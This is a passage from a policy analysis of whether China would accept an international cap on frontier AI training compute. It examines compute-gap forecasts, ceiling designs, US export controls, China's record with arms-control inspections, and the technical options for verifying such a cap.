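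Forecasts of the compute gap also disagree. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. By 2028 Nvidia should have about 11 times as much usable high-speed memory, and Epoch AI expects it to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, which makes the gap about 100 to 1. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply, it would reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's output. However, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of world AI compute, measured by electrical power, will rise from about 11 percent to around 15 percent by 2031.

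祁 suggests the gap might also grow because the best American models now help to build their successors. If so, a country that starts behind would fall further behind each year. Chinese leaders who believed this would find a freeze much more attractive than leaders who expected Huawei to catch up.

### Ceilings and proportional freezes

Whether a cap helps China depends heavily on its design. Suppose American developers can train at a level of 10 and Chinese developers at 4. A common ceiling of 3 would make new training runs equal, and the United States would give up 7 while China gave up 1. A ceiling of 6 would bind only the United States, and China could raise its level by half before reaching it. A proportional freeze, which holds each country at its current level, would keep the ratio at 10 to 4. Cutting both levels by half, to 5 and 2, would not change that ratio.

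The models each country has already trained complicate this. In the table, each model is measured by the size of its training run, with algorithms held constant.

| Limit | New American runs | New Chinese runs | Best American model | Best Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Ceiling of 6 | 6 | 4, could rise to 6 | 10 | 4, could rise to 6 |
| Ceiling of 10 | 10 | 4, could rise to 10 | 10 | 4, could rise to 10 |
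| Proportional freeze | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |

China would do best with a ceiling of 10, which would stop the United States from moving ahead and let China catch up completely. A ceiling of 3 looks the fairest, but it would leave the United States using a better model that China may not match.

Better algorithms would slowly erase the advantage of the old models. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a run of 3 could match the American 10 after about 13 months. Both countries could then build equally good models. The 2025 draft sets one ceiling for everyone rather than a proportional freeze. But that ceiling is below what both countries have already used, and the draft also restricts research on algorithms. Together, these would preserve the American lead in models for much longer than the ceiling would alone.

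A ceiling on training runs also doesn't limit how many chips each country has. If the United States kept about seven times as many as China, it could run far more copies of its models, for business or for war. It could also resume training on a much larger scale than China could if the treaty collapsed.

The comparison also depends on what would happen without a treaty. If American developers were going to reach 20 next year and Chinese developers 6, the ratio would worsen from 2.5 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1, and a proportional freeze would help China. If the Americans were going to reach 12 and the Chinese 8, the ratio would improve to 1.5 to 1, and the same freeze would hurt China.

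A deal based on relative position is also hard to reach because one country's gain is the other's loss. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, observes that each government is tempted to seek terms that leave it as strong as possible. Washington would therefore tend to favor a proportional freeze, and Beijing a ceiling near the American level. The two could agree if each feared it was about to fall behind. Otherwise, at least one would need another reason to sign, such as a shared fear of losing control of AI. Weisiger notes that it took the Cuban Missile Crisis to make the danger of nuclear war clear, and that nothing comparable has since pushed the great powers toward new limits.

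### How American chip controls change the sum

The United States already limits China's compute without a treaty. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Chinese companies responded partly by renting American chips in other countries' data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, issued a rule intended to stop companies from using this kind of remote access to get around the restrictions, and it took effect on 19 November 2026 (BIS 2026).

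According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the rule requires exporters to get a license for advanced chips if they know a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. That is roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 units each. Linked data centers count as one site. Data centers that already provided more than the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned users.

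This threshold is much looser than the limits in the 2025 draft. At full speed, 760 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks, so a Chinese company could complete a run that the draft would ban without needing licensed chips. A run a hundred times larger would take more than four years, so the rule mainly obstructs the largest runs.

Early reports suggest the rule could matter a good deal. Moonshot normally leaves about six months between major releases, and it expects this to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). With a year between releases, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, even if each new model were as good as before. Another Chinese company, Z.AI, had planned to release a model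 with roughly three trillion parameters in November. The rule could delay it until 2027, but Z.AI was already behind schedule, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers.

Chip controls make a common ceiling easier for China to accept. If Chinese developers could reach level 7 next year with free access to chips, a ceiling of 5 would keep them 2 levels below what they could achieve. If the controls hold them at 4, the same ceiling would not restrict them. But the controls also make the ceiling less useful to China, which would be allowed to train at 5 but couldn't get the chips to do it. A proportional freeze would be even worse for China, because it would be agreeing to a disadvantage that the United States had helped to create.

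The controls also give Washington less reason to make a deal. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to restrict China's access to technology and develop its own AI as fast as possible. On that view, a treaty would slow American companies in return for restraint that the controls already partly impose on China.

### Easing the controls as payment

The United States could offer to relax its export controls if China accepted a limit, which would increase K, the side benefits in the inequality. The two governments have already exchanged concessions on export controls. In November 2025 the United States suspended for one year a rule that had extended its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. China agreed to license exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*.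 The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that resuming sales of Nvidia chips was necessary to restart China's shipments of important materials, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

These trades show that Washington will bargain over its controls, but they were easy to reverse. If China stopped shipping rare earths, the United States could stop shipping chips, and neither side would have lost much. The United States would have to offer something larger and longer-lasting in exchange for an AI limit. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the American think tank CFR, estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of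 2025. Supplying three million H200s in exchange for a limit would therefore more than double China's computing power.

An offer on that scale might interest Beijing, but a smaller one would be safer for Washington, since China could keep the chips if the treaty failed. China would also have to trust that the chips would keep coming, and American policy has been unsteady. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to get a license to sell H200s to China, but the November rule tightened controls on remote access.

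China may also want imported chips less than American officials assume. The government wants Chinese companies to make their own, and large imports of Nvidia chips would take customers away from Huawei. Beijing might prefer an offer to relax controls on chip-making machines, but Washington would find that much harder to undo. Bargaining could also lead Beijing to ask for more, since, as Weisiger points out, a government that seems eager for arms control invites the other side to demand concessions in return.

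### The nuclear limits China refused

China has repeatedly refused to join the United States and Russia in limiting nuclear arsenals. Meier and Staack expect it to keep refusing while its nuclear forces are much smaller than those of the other two countries. China insists that the largest arsenals shrink first. It also worries that American missile defenses, medium-range missiles and advanced conventional weapons could prevent it from retaliating after an attack. Fu Cong, then the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, said that in these circumstances nobody could expect China to be "both transparent in doctrine and transparent in numbers".

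This refusal counts against the view that followers like common ceilings. The last American-Russian treaty, which expired in February 2026, allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, more than twice China's stockpile. China could in principle have accepted the same ceiling and kept building for years. A follower may therefore reject even a ceiling that binds only the leader if joining means revealing how many weapons it has or giving up the chance to exceed the ceiling later.

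China is no more willing to accept limits where it leads. Meier and Staack judge that it is ahead of the United States in hypersonic weapons, which are very fast maneuverable missiles, and is unlikely to discuss even transparency about them. So being behind can't fully explain its refusals. In both cases, China wants to keep building. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, concludes from the government's latest white paper that Beijing will resist any cap on its growing nuclear forces and avoid symmetric constraints. If it sees frontier AI the same way, persuading it to accept even an equal ceiling would be hard.

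The test ban, the main exception, left China behind in test data, but its leaders thought they already had enough to deter an attack. They could similarly tolerate a permanent gap in AI if they thought a good model was enough and the best one added little, but not if they expected the country ahead in AI to gain a decisive advantage.

### Accepting a limit from behind

On the instrumental reading, China might accept a common ceiling that slowed the United States first, especially if the deal gave China enough chips to reach the ceiling. It would refuse a proportional freeze unless its leaders expected to fall further behind without one. The reading fits the nuclear record fairly well, but it is hard to test because it depends on forecasts that Chinese leaders keep private. If China signed a freeze, defenders of the reading could always explain it by saying that its leaders had been pessimistic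 about Huawei's progress.

The effect of social influence is harder to predict, because accepting an unequal treaty could lower China's standing as well as raise it. China has presented itself for decades as a critic of rules that favor the strongest countries. If developing countries saw a cap as a way to protect American companies, China could gain approval by refusing it. Refusing would be more embarrassing if the cap were the same for every country and had wide support.

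The 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that this embarrassment might push China to compromise on wording to avoid blame, but not to accept a limit on what it can build. China successfully resisted calls for a moratorium on producing nuclear material for weapons. A moratorium could have slowed its buildup. On the second-to-last day, China dropped its objection to wording on transparency and reporting, which the conference's president said it did to help the meeting reach agreement. Russia then blocked the final document.

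China could accept a freeze even while behind if its leaders were persuaded that nobody should train larger models. The clearest evidence that they had been persuaded would be China signing a proportional freeze even though it expected to catch up and received no chips in return. It has not yet accepted a limit on those terms.

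## Dual use and inspection

Even if the United States and China agreed on a limit, each would need a way to check that the other was complying. Inspections may reveal secrets that would help a rival in war or business. In the inequality, V is the harm from exposing these secrets. V depends on the technology and on how much the inspected country has to hide.

### Silos, fermenters and data centers

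Almost every weapon shares technology with something civilian. Rockets carry satellites as well as warheads, and a reactor that generates electricity can also make plutonium. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe argue that this overlap causes two separate problems. When outsiders can't easily tell a technology's military use from its civilian one (low distinguishability), they have to look closely to catch cheating. When the armed forces and the economy use the technology widely (high integration), a close look exposes many secrets unrelated to the agreement.

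Missile silos are easy to tell from civilian sites, but military and civilian long-range rockets were once hard to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles. The Soviet space program used the same boosters and launch sites as the military, so the United States asked to inspect both programs, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites, while missiles sat in hardened silos. American analysts could then tell them apart, and the United States stopped asking for inspections in the talks that produced the first missile limits. Monitoring the rockets and silos also revealed little else, because long-range rockets had few uses.

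Biotechnology has both problems. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. The building around it may also hold valuable processes unrelated to any weapon. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" because governments need intrusive inspections but can't accept what those inspections would reveal. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspection system.

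A technology can also move into the dead zone. Early satellites had few uses and were easy to identify. By the 1980s armies and shipping companies relied on them, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

The table compares silos and biotechnology, as Vaynman and Volpe describe them, with a large AI training cluster. The last column is a judgment.

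| Feature | Missile silo | Biotechnology | AI training cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical signs | Large, fixed and military | Small; equipment often identical | Large buildings and heavy power use, but the same chips for every kind of work |
| Location | Isolated military ranges | Ordinary laboratories and factories | Mostly commercial data centers |
| Speed of conversion | Slow | Fast | Fast, because the operator only has to run a different program |
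| Range of uses | Few | Many civilian, few military | Many civilian and military |

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because they expect military and civilian systems to look alike until someone examines their inner workings, and they expect governments to refuse that access because the same technology will be built into so much else. They suggest regulating what countries do with AI instead of what they build. That would suit China's old preference for pledges about conduct, but other governments could respond only after the damage was done.

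Vaynman and Volpe's evidence covers 24 technologies over 29 periods, and they rate 23 of the 29 as strong support for their theory. They give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same scores. Both have narrow military use and wide civilian use, and the two uses are hard to tell apart. Yet they place biotechnology in the dead zone and chemicals among the technologies that inspectors can handle. This matches what happened, since chemicals have a working inspection system and biotechnology does not, but the scores can't explain the difference. An AI cap with equally poor scores might therefore turn out like either one.

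They also leave out technologies that support weapons but aren't weapons themselves, such as electricity and microprocessors. AI resembles those at least as much as it resembles a missile, so their conclusion about AI is an extrapolation.

A compute cap avoids part of the dual-use problem because it bans any training run above the ceiling, whether the model is meant to guide missiles or help people shop. Inspectors would only have to check whether a cluster had carried out one very large run, which is easier than working out what the model was for. But China would lose civilian models too. The cap also would not separate civilian from military facilities, so inspectors would still enter data centers that serve banks, hospitals and perhaps the army.

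### Why countries turn inspectors away

Two rivals could usually save money by agreeing to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons, but they seldom do. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, which a government could end by letting inspectors go wherever they like. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments refuse because access that proves compliance also reveals weaknesses a rival could exploit. They call this the transparency-security trade-off.

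Their model has one country that might arm in secret and another that watches it. In simplified form, the first country keeps the deal when:

**[p + (1 − p)d]B ≥ pG − c**

p is the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that monitors detect one that has not yet succeeded. B is what the country loses if the deal collapses, G is what it gains if the program succeeds, and c is what the program costs. The term in brackets is the chance that the rival finds out, either because the program succeeds and becomes obvious or because monitors catch it first.

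Suppose B is 20, G is 100, c is 1 and p is 0.1. The right side is then 9, so the chance of discovery must be at least 9/20, or 0.45, which requires d to be at least about 0.39. If a secret program could succeed twice as fast, so that p is 0.2, the right side would rise to 19 and d would have to be at least about 0.94.

The earlier condition for cheating ignored a drawback of detection. As d rises, the watching country learns more, until it would do better to exploit what it knows than to keep the deal. If that happened at d = 0.6, an agreement could hold with d anywhere from 0.39 to 0.6 for the slower program, but at no value of d for the faster one. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that better algorithms could make a cap on AI unworkable by shortening the time a secret program needs, even if the inspectors were as good as before.

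Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This result probably doesn't carry over to AI, because their model treats arming as a pure expense, so both sides save by stopping. A training run can earn money, and a government might refuse a cap for that reason alone.

Their most striking evidence comes from Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The office that had concealed the programs also protected Saddam Hussein, and he lived in the palaces large enough to hide weapons work. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. In recorded meetings, Saddam and senior officials discussed whether the inspectors' requests would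 endanger the regime. Many American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. A Chinese refusal to admit inspectors to a data center would be equally ambiguous, because China could be hiding a violation or protecting its security.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections needed for limits on armies and air forces, partly because its Admiralty feared that foreigners would discover how little war material it had in stock. The naval treaties did not need such inspections because spies could count battleships from outside the shipyard. British officials expected espionage to catch large excesses but knew it would miss small ones, so the Japanese violations that Washington missed do not necessarily show that the naval treaties needed inspections.

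The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 offers more hope. It eliminated American and Soviet land-based medium-range missiles, which were mobile and hard to track by satellite. The United States first proposed anytime, anywhere inspections, then realized it could not accept them itself. The two sides settled on narrower inspections and a sensor at one missile plant that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals' objections were meant more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power. The perceived security risk of inspection can therefore fall when engineers build a better instrument or when leaders stop believing their own security officials' warnings.

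None of these cases involves China. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse in closed countries, where newspapers reveal little and the armed forces own the sites that inspectors need to see. China's press is tightly controlled, so inspections there would reveal more new information than in a country with a freer press. But companies own many of China's large AI clusters, and a commercial data center should hold fewer military secrets than a missile plant.

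### What checking a cap would involve

Two technical reports describe the verification tools. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists three things inspectors must confirm: that a country used its declared computing power as it claims, that known data centers did no undeclared work, and that no large data center is hidden. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers many of the same methods and estimates how soon each could be ready. Scher later helped write the 2025 draft treaty.

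#### Counting chips

Inspectors would begin with a register of chips and their locations. They would visit the declared sites, check a random sample against the register, and install cameras to check that no chips left. Scher and Thiergart think a register could be working within a year. New chips are fairly easy to track because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, but millions of chips are already in use and nobody has a central list of them.

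Washington would learn from an honest register how much computing power China has, who owns it and where it is located, and could use that information to choose targets in wartime. The register would also show how well American export controls were working, and it would have to include any smuggled chips. Beijing might want an amnesty for those chips before it handed over the list.

Servers at known places could instead check a chip's location remotely by sending it a signal and timing its answer, which limits how far away it can be. This could reveal only a rough position, without on-site visits. But each chip must hold a secret digital key to prove its identity, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough against a determined government. They estimate that secure new chips would take at least two years to develop. A separate device fitted beside existing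 chips might take one or two years to develop, plus about a year more to manufacture and install.

#### Power and network data

Meters outside the chips can record how much electricity a cluster uses, which shows how busy it is. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to tell from power use alone what kind of work the chips were doing, especially if a government were trying to mislead the inspectors. A network tap, which can copy the data that passes between chips, is more informative because a large training run requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data. That data can also expose the model itself, so a sealed device that both countries had examined would have to analyze it on site and report only the result.

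Even routine records become revealing as they accumulate. Daley notes that outages would show how reliable a country's computing is, and that the timing of activity could reveal a laboratory's schedule of experiments.

Scher and Thiergart favor a method that would avoid much of this. Engineers could connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything outside. The groups could still answer users' questions, because sending text requires little data, but they could not efficiently work together on one large training run. Inspectors would need to see the wiring but not the code. This would fit China's economic plans better than most methods, since those plans depend mainly on using AI. A company that wanted to train permitted models would still need some clusters with fast links, and inspectors would need to check those more closely.

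#### Records of the work

Data centers could also keep a log of what each chip did. Inspectors would re-run a sample of the logged work in a separate data center that both countries trusted and see whether the results matched. They would then add up the chip hours that the logs explained and check that the unexplained hours were too few for a banned run.

This calculation depends heavily on how strict the cap is. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the 2025 draft, needs about 281,000 chip-hours at full speed. If the logs accounted for 95 percent of the site's time, the missing 5 percent would be 360,000 chip-hours, more than enough for such a run.

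Baker and colleagues designed their methods for larger activities, which use thousands of chips for several months. They warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise. Two thousand H100s running at full speed for two months would reach about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the draft's ceiling. A looser cap would therefore slow China's growth less and require it to open fewer records.

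Re-running a company's work in a trusted data center puts its most valuable secrets at risk, because the data center must receive some of the code and data the company used. Building the data center would also be hard, because each government would have to believe that the other had not tampered with it.

#### People

On-site inspections, staff interviews and rewards for whistleblowers need little new technology. Baker and colleagues caution that nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Whistleblowing would probably reveal less in China, where an engineer who told foreigners about a secret state project would risk an espionage charge. Intelligence agencies would also keep spying, whatever the treaty allowed.

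| Method | What it would help to show | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and site visits | How many chips a country has and where | Wartime targets, smuggled chips, effect of export controls |
| Location checks by the chip | That a chip has not moved | Rough location; the country may also suspect hidden functions |
| Power meters | How busy a cluster is | Outages, spare capacity, pace of development |
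| Network taps | Whether chips are working together on one run | The model and its training methods, if the device leaks |
| Re-running logged work | That the logs are true | Code and data, if the trusted site leaks |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | Anything the staff know |

Baker and colleagues conclude that governments could eventually build six largely independent layers of checks, so that a failure in one would not ruin the rest. Many of the devices needed for these checks did not exist when they wrote. Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. A cap signed soon would therefore rely on human inspectors and direct access, which China has most reason to dislike. If the two countries waited for better devices, inspections could be less intrusive, but developers would keep training larger models in the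 meantime.

### Can better monitoring make a deal harder?

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each inspection was also a chance to spy. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, begins with this episode because both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a scientist.

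He argues that AI could make such disputes harder to settle. Software that can find a banned training run in large amounts of power and chip data can also work out things that nobody agreed to disclose, such as a laboratory's schedule or how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power. The inspected country also has to worry that a rival could store today's records and analyze them with newer software in five years, so it hands over less. Opponents of the deal in the rival country then point to the gaps and demand more access, which makes the inspected country more nervous.

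Better software can make a deal more dangerous, but it doesn't have to. In Coe and Vaynman's model, it has two opposite effects. It lets inspectors detect violations just as reliably with less access, which makes a deal safer, but it also lets them extract more secrets from whatever they see, which makes a deal more dangerous. Daley gives good reasons to take the second effect seriously but does not show that it is usually larger.

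Daley's main remedy is to design instruments that report only whether a country is complying, and to let the inspected country check what they recorded. The sensor at the Soviet missile plant did something similar. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that the method would work for frontier AI against a hostile government. He also has in mind a milder agreement than a cap, one that would require countries to declare large runs and let others monitor them but would not prevent the runs.

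*AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that nobody could tell a research program that obeyed an AI treaty from one that broke it, because AI has no measurable equivalent of a warship's tonnage. It recommends talking to China but signing nothing, and cites the Soviet Union, which built a huge biological weapons program after signing the convention that banned such weapons.

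Daley replies, in effect, that a large training run is fairly visible because it needs chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is finished. FLOP also serves some of the same purpose as tonnage did, because both measure size as a proxy for capability. R Street's naval example is weaker than its biological one. R Street blames the collapse of the Washington treaty partly on poor verification, but Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving, and better inspection would not have kept it in.

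R Street's case is stronger if it is about what a model can do. Better algorithms can produce a dangerous model from a permitted training run, and developers can improve a finished model by letting it spend longer on each problem, with no new training run to detect. If China reaches its targets for the use of AI, it will also have many large clusters doing lawful work, and satellite photographs won't show what any of them is computing. So outsiders could probably tell that China had the means to break a cap, but they would need its cooperation to learn whether it had done so.

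### China's record with inspectors

Outsiders have to piece together official Chinese thinking on inspection from public sources, as Zhao (2022) did in *China's Approach to Arms Control Verification*, a review for an American weapons laboratory. China's public statements may differ from what officials say in private, but they have been consistent, at least on nuclear weapons. China's State Council Information Office wrote in 2025 that each country should decide for itself how open to be, and that openness about intentions and policies matters most in practice. Meier and Staack report that China took a similar position at the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

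China has a military reason for this secrecy. *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that Chinese analysts have long worried about American missile defenses. If the United States also knew where every Chinese missile was, it could destroy many of them in a first strike, leaving fewer for those defenses to stop.

#### Thirty votes

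The hardest bargaining over inspection came at the end of the test ban talks in 1996. The treaty lets a member that suspects a secret explosion ask for inspectors to visit the site, and a 51-member Executive Council votes on the request. China wanted to require a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes, before an inspection could begin. A June draft required a simple majority of 26. China and the United States settled on 30 votes.

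The four extra votes mean that 22 members can block an inspection by voting against it or abstaining, compared with 26 under the June draft. China also objected to letting members base an inspection request on their own intelligence. The United States had by far the best satellites, and Chinese officials feared that it could use them to steer inspectors toward sites it wanted to see. The final text allows such intelligence if the member collected it in line with international law.

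Since signing, China has helped build the monitoring network, although it withheld data for a time. The State Council Information Office reports that six stations in China have been certified since December 2016, most recently one at Kunming in August 2025 that detects very low-pitched sound. These stations can detect an explosion in China or elsewhere, but they don't give foreigners access to weapons laboratories.

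#### Chemical plants

China has much more experience with inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 inspections, 508 of them at civilian plants, according to the State Council Information Office. That is about 25 a year since the convention took effect, and more than any other member has received. China also declared former facilities for making chemical weapons and opened them to inspectors.

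China's record under the Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that it can accept foreign inspectors inside a large civilian industry. Chemical plants have trade secrets, and the officials who handle the visits now have decades of practice. But the convention was unusually easy to accept. Chemical companies in several countries had pressed negotiators to limit what inspectors could see, as Vaynman and Volpe note. By its own account, China had also already shut down its old weapons program, so inspections of the former facilities revealed little about its current strength.

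China also gained from membership. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out, and it obliges Japan to pay for destroying the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. The State Council Information Office complains that Japan has missed four deadlines for finishing this. Some of the 193 inspections outside civilian industry probably dealt with those weapons, and there the inspectors were checking Japan's promises at least as much as China's.

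The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, including a military base. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. China accepted this in 1993, which counts against the view that it agrees only to harmless inspections. But the convention lets the host shield equipment and papers unrelated to chemical weapons, and no member requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years. China may have correctly expected that the rule would not be used.

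#### Civilian reactors

Countries without nuclear weapons must place all their civilian nuclear material under the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards. China, as a recognized nuclear power, offers a list of civilian facilities, and the agency chooses which ones to inspect. The list never includes weapons sites. The inspections make China look fairer to countries that have to accept full inspection, and they reveal few of its secrets.

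China has also called for a verified treaty on biological weapons and a verified ban on producing nuclear material for bombs. Both would bring inspectors closer to sensitive work. But the United States rejected a draft inspection system for biological weapons in 2001, and talks on nuclear material have been stalled for decades, so China has not had to show that it would open its own sites.

### The Nvidia summons

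On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited recent calls by members of the US Congress for exported AI chips to be able to verify their location, but it published no proof that the H20 could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or remote kill switches.

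Beijing was objecting to something very close to the location checks that Scher and Thiergart describe. For Washington, a chip whose location can be verified would help enforce a cap, but a Chinese official could see it as an American device inside a Chinese data center, sending data to people who might one day switch it off. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the main weaknesses of checks built into chips.

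The dispute doesn't prove that China would reject such checks in a treaty. The proposals in Congress were one-sided, with American officials checking Chinese buyers, whereas a treaty would put the same devices in American data centers too. Beijing also had a commercial motive, since suspicion of Nvidia helps Huawei. But even under a treaty, a Chinese engineer couldn't easily confirm that a chip designed in California and made in Taiwan has no hidden functions, and an American engineer would have the same trouble with a Huawei chip. Beijing would probably find it easier to accept a separate device, built to a design both sides had examined and fitted to each other's chips.

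### Growing ease or limited exposure?

Taking part in arms control doesn't seem to have made Chinese officials more comfortable with inspection. If it had, they should have accepted more of it over time, including in places that hold real secrets. But China accepted challenge inspections in 1993, then asked for a much more restrictive inspection rule in the test ban three years later. It has had inspectors in its chemical plants since the 1990s, yet its position on nuclear transparency has hardly changed.

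| Arrangement | What inspectors may see | What protects China's secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Civilian facilities on China's list | Weapons sites are not on the list |
| Routine chemical inspections | Declared plants and former weapons facilities | Limits on access within each plant |
| Challenge inspections for chemical weapons | In principle, any site | The host may shield unrelated equipment; hardly a practical threat so far |
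| Test ban inspections | The area of a suspected explosion | 30 of 51 votes required; treaty not in force |

Limited exposure explains the table better. China has been cooperative where inspectors saw civilian industry or closed programs, and cautious where they might approach its nuclear forces. The instrumental reading predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove it, because a government that had come to believe in inspection would also protect its most dangerous secrets, as the United States does. Practice may also have had a smaller effect, because Chinese ministries now know how to prepare a factory for a visit and keep inspectors away from what they shouldn't see. A similar visit to a data center should therefore worry them less than it would have in 1990.

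On this record, China might well accept a register of commercial chips and managed visits to the data centers of companies such as Alibaba if American companies accepted the same. Military and intelligence clusters would be much harder to include, and a cap that left them out would not cover the training runs that each government feared most.

A compromise modelled on the test ban would let inspectors into a military site only after a vote. The test ban gives inspectors up to six days to arrive after a request, which is soon enough for an underground explosion because its traces last for weeks. The same delay would work badly for AI, because a cluster of 10,000 H100s at full speed could complete five runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in six days. A strict cap would therefore need monitors or instruments in place before a run began, and none of the arrangements in the table gives foreigners a permanent presence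 at a Chinese military site.

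## Giving up a weapon whose value is unknown

When China stopped nuclear testing in 1996, its scientists could estimate what another test would add. Nobody can yet estimate what a frontier AI model larger than any that exists today would add. It might decide a war, or it might do little that smaller models can't. The value of O in the inequality, which represents the military options given up, is therefore a guess. This uncertainty may change the kind of limit a government wants.

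### What the Chinese military expects

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), divide their modernization into three steps. Mechanization brought modern machines, informatization linked them with networks and data, and "intelligentization" adds AI. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that the armed forces should use more unmanned and intelligent technology and gradually build an intelligentized military system (Xinhua, 2026). The US Defense Department thinks China expects intelligentization to be the next revolution in military affairs, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*.

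Chinese military writers expect AI above all to speed up decisions. Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (2026), writing in the military newspaper *PLA Daily*, describe software that sifts battlefield data in seconds or less and lists possible plans with each one's chance of success and expected losses. The commander then picks a good plan quickly instead of searching for the best one. In the same newspaper, Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng (2026) expect people to approve each step at first, then only to supervise, and possibly to have no role in the end. They also think the side whose systems learn faster will gain a larger advantage the longer a war lasts.

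If they are right, starting late would put China at a serious disadvantage. Zhang Xicheng (2026), another *PLA Daily* writer, warns that a force that falls even slightly behind will hardly get another chance to overtake, and that failing to respond is the greatest risk. The tone used to be more hopeful. CSET noted in 2024 that a Chinese general had called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors.

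The same newspaper also prints doubts. Zhang Xicheng calls advanced equipment an ornament if its data are not connected and no one is trained to use it. An October commentary, "Military Rules Before Algorithms" (2026), argues that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war only after armies changed their organization and tactics. According to the Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), the PLA scholar Wang Ronghui holds that winning still takes human initiative and creativity.

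Articles like these are partly meant to motivate officers, so they are weak evidence of what China's leaders privately think AI is worth. What the PLA tries to buy is better evidence.

### What the PLA is buying

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 public requests for AI-related goods and services the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted tools to find ships and submarines, disrupt satellites, make fake videos and help commanders make decisions. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. But most of the budgets were small, many deadlines were only three to six months away, and none of the requests was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues read this as experimentation. Their data exclude secret programs and don't show which projects worked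 or which ones the PLA adopted.

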